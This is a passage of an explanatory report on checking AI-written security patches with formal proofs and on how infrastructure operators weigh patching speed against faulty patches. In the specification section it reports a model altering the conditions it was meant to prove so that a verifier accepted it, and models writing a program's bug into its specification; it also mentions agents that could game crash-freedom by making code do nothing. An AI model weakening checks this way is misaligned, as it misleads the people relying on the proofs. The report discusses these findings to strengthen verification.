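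The project also exposed a weakness of equivalence as a goal, since a faithful rewrite keeps the original's mistakes. The C and Rust versions agreed in all 54,019 runs of the final comparison, but both calculated some frame sizes wrongly, occasionally as zero. This bug could make video set-up fail, and another developer had already proposed a patch for it. Klaus reviewed that patch, found that the code could still produce a zero size in one way, and submitted a follow-up patch series.

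### What proofs used to cost, and what they cost now

The best-known verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C code. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years. The figures exclude 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code that the group had not verified. Few software projects could put in this much work, and Linux is thousands of times larger than seL4.

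AI has considerably reduced the labour of writing proofs, most clearly in cryptography. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that a system called CryptoProver wrote the proofs for curve25519-dalek, a widely used encryption library, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The library's own developers had needed three people for five months. CryptoProver started with the specifications of the library's public functions already written, so the comparison somewhat overstates the labour it saved. It also verified an encryption routine that nobody had verified before, so it was not merely repeating proofs from its training data.

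Other code is harder to verify. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers part of the compression library in which an attacker planted a backdoor in 2024. AI agents needed 1,595 sessions over 70 days, and the proof for one function is 183,268 lines long. People kept control of the specifications. The proofs show that the code handles memory safely, but they don't rule out a deliberate backdoor, which can also be memory-safe.

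Large codebases are hard to verify even when a project is well supported. Volunteers and companies have been verifying Rust's standard library since November 2024, and it has about 34,000 functions, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that coverage from handwritten specifications stopped growing around October 2025, at only a small fraction of the library. A tool that generates proof tasks automatically has since extended the coverage. The effort has found no new memory vulnerabilities, but it has found functions whose documentation misstated what callers must do to use them safely.

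### AI agents that patch code and then prove it

Some systems verify patches as part of the repair process. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes one in which a model repairs code, a verification tool called ESBMC checks the patch, and the cycle repeats until the check succeeds. The system also compares the code's branch count before and after the patch to make sure the program hasn't changed drastically. This is a weak safeguard, since replacing `<` with `<=` can change the program's behavior without changing the number of branches.

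Anthropic and the verification company Theorem went much further with OSS-Verify, which *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed generated input to a library. OSS-Verify uses each harness as the specification and has a Claude agent prove that the harness never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 MB. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the system generates a new specification for the patched program, which the agent must then prove.

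An agent could prevent a program from crashing by making it do nothing, so OSS-Verify penalises patches and logs every one for audit. It also gives the agent credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, much like the set D above. The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but a proof checker verifies it, so nobody needs to read it.

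These proofs cover only what the harness does with the library. Lim and colleagues give an example in which a library function reads a chunk of data from a stream and limits the request to the stream's total length instead of the remaining length. The harness reads once and closes the stream, so the proof succeeds. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end.

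In 29 of the verified libraries, the harnesses used on average only 22.1% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses, which use 89.3% of these functions and call them in any permitted order. The broader harnesses are harder to prove because the proof has to hold after any sequence of calls, and the researchers have published them as open challenges. Their group specialises in fuzzing and is promoting its own alternative, but a reader can check the two-read example by hand.

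### Who writes the specification

Most infrastructure code has no formal specification, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the cost of writing one as the main obstacle to wider use of formal verification. A proof also requires an exact mathematical definition of what each statement in the programming language does, which some old languages lack. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor gives the example of COBOL, which many banks still use.

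However, a patch rarely needs a specification of the whole program. One property may be enough to show that the flaw is gone, and the old program can serve as the specification for harmless inputs. This works well when the property concerns one component, as in plexus-utils. It would have been much harder for Copy Fail, where the relevant property is that users cannot change files without permission. A proof would have had to cover the encryption code, the interface that exposed it to ordinary programs, and the kernel's file cache.

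Asking a model to write the specification is particularly risky for a security patch, because the model is given code that is known to be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs paired with descriptions of what the programs should do. The verifier usually did not accept the faulty program. When it would have accepted one, the most common reason was that the model had written the program's mistake into the specification, which explained 82% of such cases for GPT-5.5. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was both valid and consistent with the requirement.

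Models can also weaken a specification someone else wrote. *LiveFMBench* (2026) includes a case in which a model changed the conditions it was supposed to prove, and the verifier accepted the result. A project should therefore keep the specification where the patching agent cannot edit it, as it should with tests.

A specification from someone who knows the code can make bugs much easier to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to argue, without a proof checker, that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to infer the rule the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The task was to find bugs rather than approve patches, but a reviewer judging a patch also needs to know the rule.

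Supporters of formal proof argue that people can review a short specification more reliably than a long patch. According to the *libshrincs* project (2026), a cryptographic library with mostly AI-written proofs, reviewers can concentrate on whether the definitions and assumptions are right. This helps little in the copying example, because the specification is about as long as the code. It helps more when a simple rule governs complex code, as with an archive library. Lim and colleagues found their harnesses easy to review, but they left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each of these encryption libraries has more than 2,000 public functions, and a harness for all of them would have been too long to review properly.

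### What lies outside the proof

CryptoProver's proofs cover the results of the encryption code but not how long the code takes to run. An attacker who can measure small differences in running time may be able to work out a secret key, so a patch could preserve every result and still leak the key. OSS-Verify's proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers and industrial controllers use other processors. Proofs about a library's code also don't rule out vulnerabilities created when an operator switches off the library's security checks in a configuration file.

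A proof also depends on software it assumes to be correct. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The main theorem states that decompressing the program's own compressed output returns the original data (Lean, 2026). The theorem doesn't cover files an attacker has built by hand. The blogger kirancodes later found two bugs outside the proofs. One let an attacker disrupt the program in a way no specification had ruled out, and the other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs.

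Even the proof checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof appear valid. The Lean developers have fixed it, and other groups have written independent checkers, so a project can run an important proof through several. Such bugs matter more when an AI writes the proof, because an agent that tries thousands of variations could trigger one by accident and produce a false proof.

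Replacing a test suite with a proof would be a mistake. The seL4 developers still run functional and performance tests on their verified kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

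## Deploying patches in critical infrastructure: error against delay

A merged patch protects a power station only after the operator installs it, which can take months. Faulty AI-generated patches give operators a reason to test for longer, but attackers use AI too, which makes waiting more dangerous.

### Why operators patch slowly

Installing a patch often means restarting the machine. An office computer can restart overnight, but a refinery or a substation runs around the clock, so its operator saves changes for planned outages. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American power grid. Its patching standard, *CIP-007-6*, lets a utility schedule a fix for the "next scheduled outage of at least two days duration" instead of setting a calendar date. The utility may also hold back changes when demand is high or bad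 weather threatens.

The operator often needs someone else's approval as well. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, the company that supplied the control system may first have to check that its own software still works. For safety systems, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure rises too far, the international standard IEC 61508 also requires engineers to analyse how a software change affects safety and repeat the relevant tests.

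Hospitals wait for manufacturers to validate patches for scanners and infusion pumps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't usually need to review a change that only strengthens a device's security, so the manufacturer's testing probably causes more of the delay than FDA review does.

Some equipment is too old to patch. A controller can stay in service for decades and outlast its manufacturer. NERC does not expect utilities to find patches for devices whose manufacturer no longer exists or whose software nobody can update. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order from the US regulator that approves NERC's standards, explains that exceptions exist because in 2008 the regulator did not want its first cybersecurity rules to force utilities to scrap long-lived equipment early.

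Even a correct patch can disturb the system around it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* reports examples from a study by the security vendor Tuskira. A memory fix can change a program's timing, a stricter input check can reject messages the program used to accept, and an upgrade to one library can force upgrades to others. Companies commonly spend two to six weeks validating a patch for an ordinary software package, and longer for embedded, cryptographic or regulated components. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and a working fix on a company's machines.

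### What the rules require

NERC requires utilities to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. For each patch that applies to their systems, they then have 35 days to install it or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A patch released just after one check could therefore wait 70 days before the utility has to do either. The plan can run for any length of time, and a senior manager can approve an extension. According to NERC's guidance, the aim is for utilities to know about and manage their flaws, not to install every patch, because changing a running system is sometimes riskier than leaving the flaw open.

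A companion standard, CIP-010, covers changes to these systems. Before installing software, a utility must verify its source and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. For the most important systems, the utility must also test changes first where technically feasible. It must check that the change doesn't damage the system's security controls, but it doesn't have to show that the patch closes the flaw.

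FERC approved successors to both standards in March 2026, and they take effect in 2028. The new patching standard, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, keeps both 35-day periods.

A commentator on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, criticises the patching rule for ignoring how dangerous each flaw is. A utility has to deal with every applicable security patch, even one that removes almost no risk, and this takes time away from more serious flaws. The criticism is fair, though a utility can at least set a distant date for fixing a minor flaw.

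The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does rank flaws by risk in a directive from June 2026. It binds federal civilian agencies but not private utilities. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists the four criteria:

- whether the flaw is exposed to the public internet
- whether CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities includes it
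- whether attackers can automate the exploit
- how much control over the system a successful attack gives

Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four criteria. Less dangerous flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The law firm Wiley calls three days extremely aggressive in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* and notes that the deadline assumes a patch or mitigation already exists.

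The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places its duties on manufacturers instead of operators. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products' security regularly, and supply free security updates during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security updates separately from new features, which gives operators a smaller change to test. They must also report an actively exploited vulnerability to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it. Under the Act, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of the rest on 11 December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

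Neither the two NERC standards nor the Cyber Resilience Act has separate requirements for AI-written code, so a patch has to meet the same conditions whether a person or an AI wrote it. CISA and its partner agencies in six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for operators who use AI systems in their plants, for instance to predict when a pump will fail. An ordinary control program with an AI-written patch falls outside the guidance's stated scope because it contains no AI system.

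Operators may install AI-generated patches without knowing it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list the software components in a product, but the list doesn't show who wrote each line. Labelling AI-generated patches would help operators only if those patches needed different checks. Evidence of how the supplier tested a patch would be useful for any patch.

### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

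On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Hospitals postponed procedures, some emergency call centres lost their systems, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

The update contained data about suspicious behaviour that Falcon should look for, so it wasn't a security patch in the usual sense. It also wasn't AI-generated. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the new file relied on 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read that value and the tests passed. The new file made the program read past the end of the list. Because part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed.

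A plausible patch can likewise pass every test and still fail because no test reaches the faulty part. CrowdStrike's customers also had little chance to catch the error. Many had set Falcon to stay a version behind the latest release, but this setting applied only to the program, not to its data files, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers at once.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines had crashed and could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files, so that a faulty one should reach only a few machines before somebody notices.

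### How quickly attackers exploit published flaws

Delaying a patch has also become more dangerous. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In 2023, Mandiant counted 41 flaws that were first exploited after a patch was available. Attackers exploited 12% of these within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

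These figures include only exploited flaws, and attackers ignore most published flaws. They also predate current AI models. In the P2Patch experiment, even a small model wrote working exploits when given a flaw's description and location. An attacker can get much of the same information from a public patch, although real targets have defences that a test environment lacks.

Defenders are much slower. CyberScoop quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

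Anthropic advises developers to release security fixes faster and network defenders to spend less time testing and deploying them because, it argues, models like Mythos Preview make it much quicker and cheaper to find and exploit flaws. The advice does not include a measurement of how much sooner attacks now begin, and it does not distinguish between office networks and control systems, where a bad patch can do far more damage. Operators can shorten testing most safely by automating the tests or starting them sooner. Operators who skip tests save the same time but will install more bad patches.

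### Weighing a bad patch against a late one

An operator can install a new patch at once and review it afterwards, or review it before installing it. A simple model compares the expected losses. The values below are illustrative:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance per day that an attacker exploits the open flaw at this site | 0.1% or 1% |
| D | Days the review takes | 14 |
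| f | Chance that the patch fails to fix the flaw | 0.5 |
| n | Chance that the patch does harm | 0.25 |
| c | Share of harmful patches that the review catches | 0.7 |
| L | Loss from an attack | $10 million |
| M | Loss from a harmful patch | $1 million |

The expected losses are:

```
install first:  h × D × f × L  +  n × M
review first:   h × D × L      +  (1 − c) × n × M
```

If the operator installs first, an attack during the review can succeed only if the patch failed, but every harmful patch does its damage. If the operator reviews first, the flaw stays open for the whole review, but only the harmful patches that the review missed do damage. Installing first is therefore better when:

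```
h × D × (1 − f) × L  >  c × n × M
```

The left side is the attack loss that early installation prevents, and the right side is the patch damage that the review prevents.

| Daily chance of exploitation | Attack loss prevented by installing first | Patch damage prevented by reviewing first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $70,000 | $175,000 | Review first |
| 1% | $700,000 | $175,000 | Install first |

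The two choices break even at a daily chance of 0.25%. The values of f and n are close to the failure rates in the FLAWED study, so a patch that a supplier has tested and released should do better. The value of c is a guess, since nobody has measured how many harmful patches operators catch in review.

Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a great deal:

| Assumptions | Break-even daily chance |
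|---|---|
| As above | 0.25% |
| A harmful patch costs as much as an attack | 2.5% |
| The review takes 3 days and catches just as much | 1.2% |
| The patch fails 7% of the time and does harm 5% of the time | 0.03% |

In a control system, a harmful patch can stop a plant or disable a safety function, so the second row may be the realistic one. In that case, reviewing first is better even at a daily chance of 1%. The last row uses roughly the defect rates that Li and Paxson found for human-written patches. With patches that good, waiting two weeks is rarely worthwhile unless the flaw is very hard to reach. Better AI-generated patches would therefore both prevent errors and justify shorter reviews.

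The hardest value to estimate is h. The public Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit each catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. A daily chance of 0.25% corresponds to about 7% over 30 days. Because the system covers attacks anywhere in the world, its score is usually too high for any one plant, though it may be too low for a plant that a hostile state has targeted.

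The model also treats each site separately. If a thousand hospitals install the same harmful patch on the same morning, they can't send patients to each other or share the few technicians who know how to repair the machines. The total damage is then more than a thousand times the damage from one hospital failing alone. A capable attacker can also hit many sites at once, so the risk of simultaneous failures doesn't always favour waiting.

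### When a failed patch closes the case

The model omits an important risk of failed patches. After installing a patch, the operator usually marks the flaw as closed, removes any temporary protection and moves on to the next flaw. If the patch failed, the flaw is still open but nobody is watching it.

An incomplete patch can cost far more than a two-week delay, since incomplete human-written patches typically stayed that way for about six months. If an open flaw has a 0.1% chance of being exploited each day, it has about a 16% chance over six months. If the patch is as likely to fail as to work, the expected loss is about $820,000. In the same example, installing first prevented only $70,000 in attack losses.

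Reviewing a patch before installation avoids this harm only if the review detects that the patch did not fix the flaw. Testing for outages will not detect this, so someone has to try other attacks on the patched system. The operator can also install the patch first and run these tests afterwards, as long as the flaw stays on the list of open problems until the tests are finished. However, busy staff may skip the later tests once the patch seems to work.

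### Protecting systems while the review continues

While they test and review a patch, operators can protect the system by blocking the vulnerable service at the firewall, switching off a feature, or restricting who can log in. If such a measure cuts the daily chance of exploitation from 1% to 0.1%, the better choice in the example changes from installing first to reviewing first. NERC notes that one measure can cover several flaws, since disabling a service protects against every flaw that attackers can reach only through it.

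Temporary measures can fail in the same ways as patches. A firewall rule that recognises only the published attack will miss a variation, as Electron's list of forbidden patterns did. A rule that is too broad can block commands the plant needs. But an operator can usually remove a firewall rule in minutes without touching the controller.

Isolating a system from other networks also reduces the risk, including from flaws that nobody has found yet. Isolated systems still need patches, though, and NERC's standard covers standalone systems because someone could bring in malicious code, deliberately or by accident. The setting also affects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw. Copy Fail, for example, is useful only to an attacker who can run a program on the machine, which is easy on a server with hundreds of users and much harder on a controller in a locked room.

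Anthropic also recommends measures that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs. Logs are particularly useful when a patch might have failed, because they can reveal an attack on a flaw the operator thinks is fixed.

A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty patch. A utility might install the patch first on a test system, then on one controller from a redundant pair, then at one substation, and only later everywhere else. If a harmful patch stops the first two of 100 identical controllers, the other 98 keep running, but they keep the original flaw until the utility has a better patch.

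A staged rollout catches sudden failures much better than those that develop slowly or appear only under certain conditions. A crash like CrowdStrike's would have appeared on the first machines within minutes. The memory leak in the AI-written systemd patch might take weeks to cause trouble, and operators might not send an emergency-only valve command at all during the rollout. Incomplete fixes are even harder to notice, because the first machines will run normally unless someone attacks them.

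Operators also need a way to undo the update without a working network connection, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A plant can keep a standby controller on the old version, or store a complete copy of the old system that staff can restore on site. Restoring the old version brings back the original flaw, which attackers may know about by then, so the operator should keep the temporary protection in place until the new version has proved stable.

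Patching effort should depend on the risk. Help Net Security describes Tuskira's example of a company that runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx, which has a critical flaw. The company first rules out copies that lack the vulnerable component, the vulnerable settings or a connection to the public internet. Three copies remain that anyone can reach without logging in and that no web firewall protects. These need emergency action, while the others can wait for a staged rollout or stay as they are, with the reasons recorded. The numbers are invented, but CISA's 1% and 60% figures from a real agency show a similar pattern.

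This sorting depends on an accurate inventory of equipment and software, which many old plants lack. It is also based only on the danger of the flaw, but for an AI-generated patch the operator should also consider the danger of the change. A patch that adds a length check to a log viewer needs less review than one that rewrites how a controller reads its sensors, even if both flaws have the same severity score.

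### Adapting fixes to old versions

Many operators run older versions of software and need backports, sometimes several for the same flaw. According to Tuskira, a single flaw in ImageMagick can spread to 18 or more packages.

*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, published in August 2026, covers C and C++ programs. PortGPT's 36 fully validated patches out of 45 were the best result, and a general coding agent with the same model managed 17. The researchers also compared PortGPT's patches with the official adaptations in a larger set of 634 cases:

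| What had to change in the original fix | Agreed with the official version, of 634 cases | Fully validated, of 45 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% of 162 | 11 of 12 |
| Only its position in the code | 74.4% of 297 | 14 of 14 |
| Names or syntax | 49.4% of 79 | 5 of 7 |
| Logic or structure | 24.0% of 96 | 6 of 12 |

The 80% success rate in the smaller set is probably too optimistic for old industrial systems. The researchers call those results exploratory. The more an old version differs from the current one, the more likely a fix is to need structural changes, and PortGPT did worst on those fixes. It also produced no acceptable patch for any fix with more than 500 changed lines.

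However, agreement with the official version can underrate a tool, since a different patch may also be correct. It can also overrate a tool, as in one case where PortGPT's code matched the official version exactly but the patched program still failed validation. PortGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. Simply returning the test results to the tool raised the total only from 36 to 37.

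The researchers examined 120 failed attempts by the different tools to make fixes that needed syntactic or structural changes. In 39% of them, the tool made only part of a change that had to cover several functions or files. One Linux change had to pass a new setting through a chain of four functions. PortGPT defined the setting with an incorrect value and left out all eight edits needed to use it.

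Every fix in the benchmark started from an official patch that developers had already accepted. If an AI wrote the original patch and the patch closes only one of several attack paths, even a perfect adaptation will leave the others open. An older version may also contain vulnerable code that the developers have since removed, so the official patch does not address it. An operator with a ten-year-old system therefore needs attack and regression tests on that exact version.
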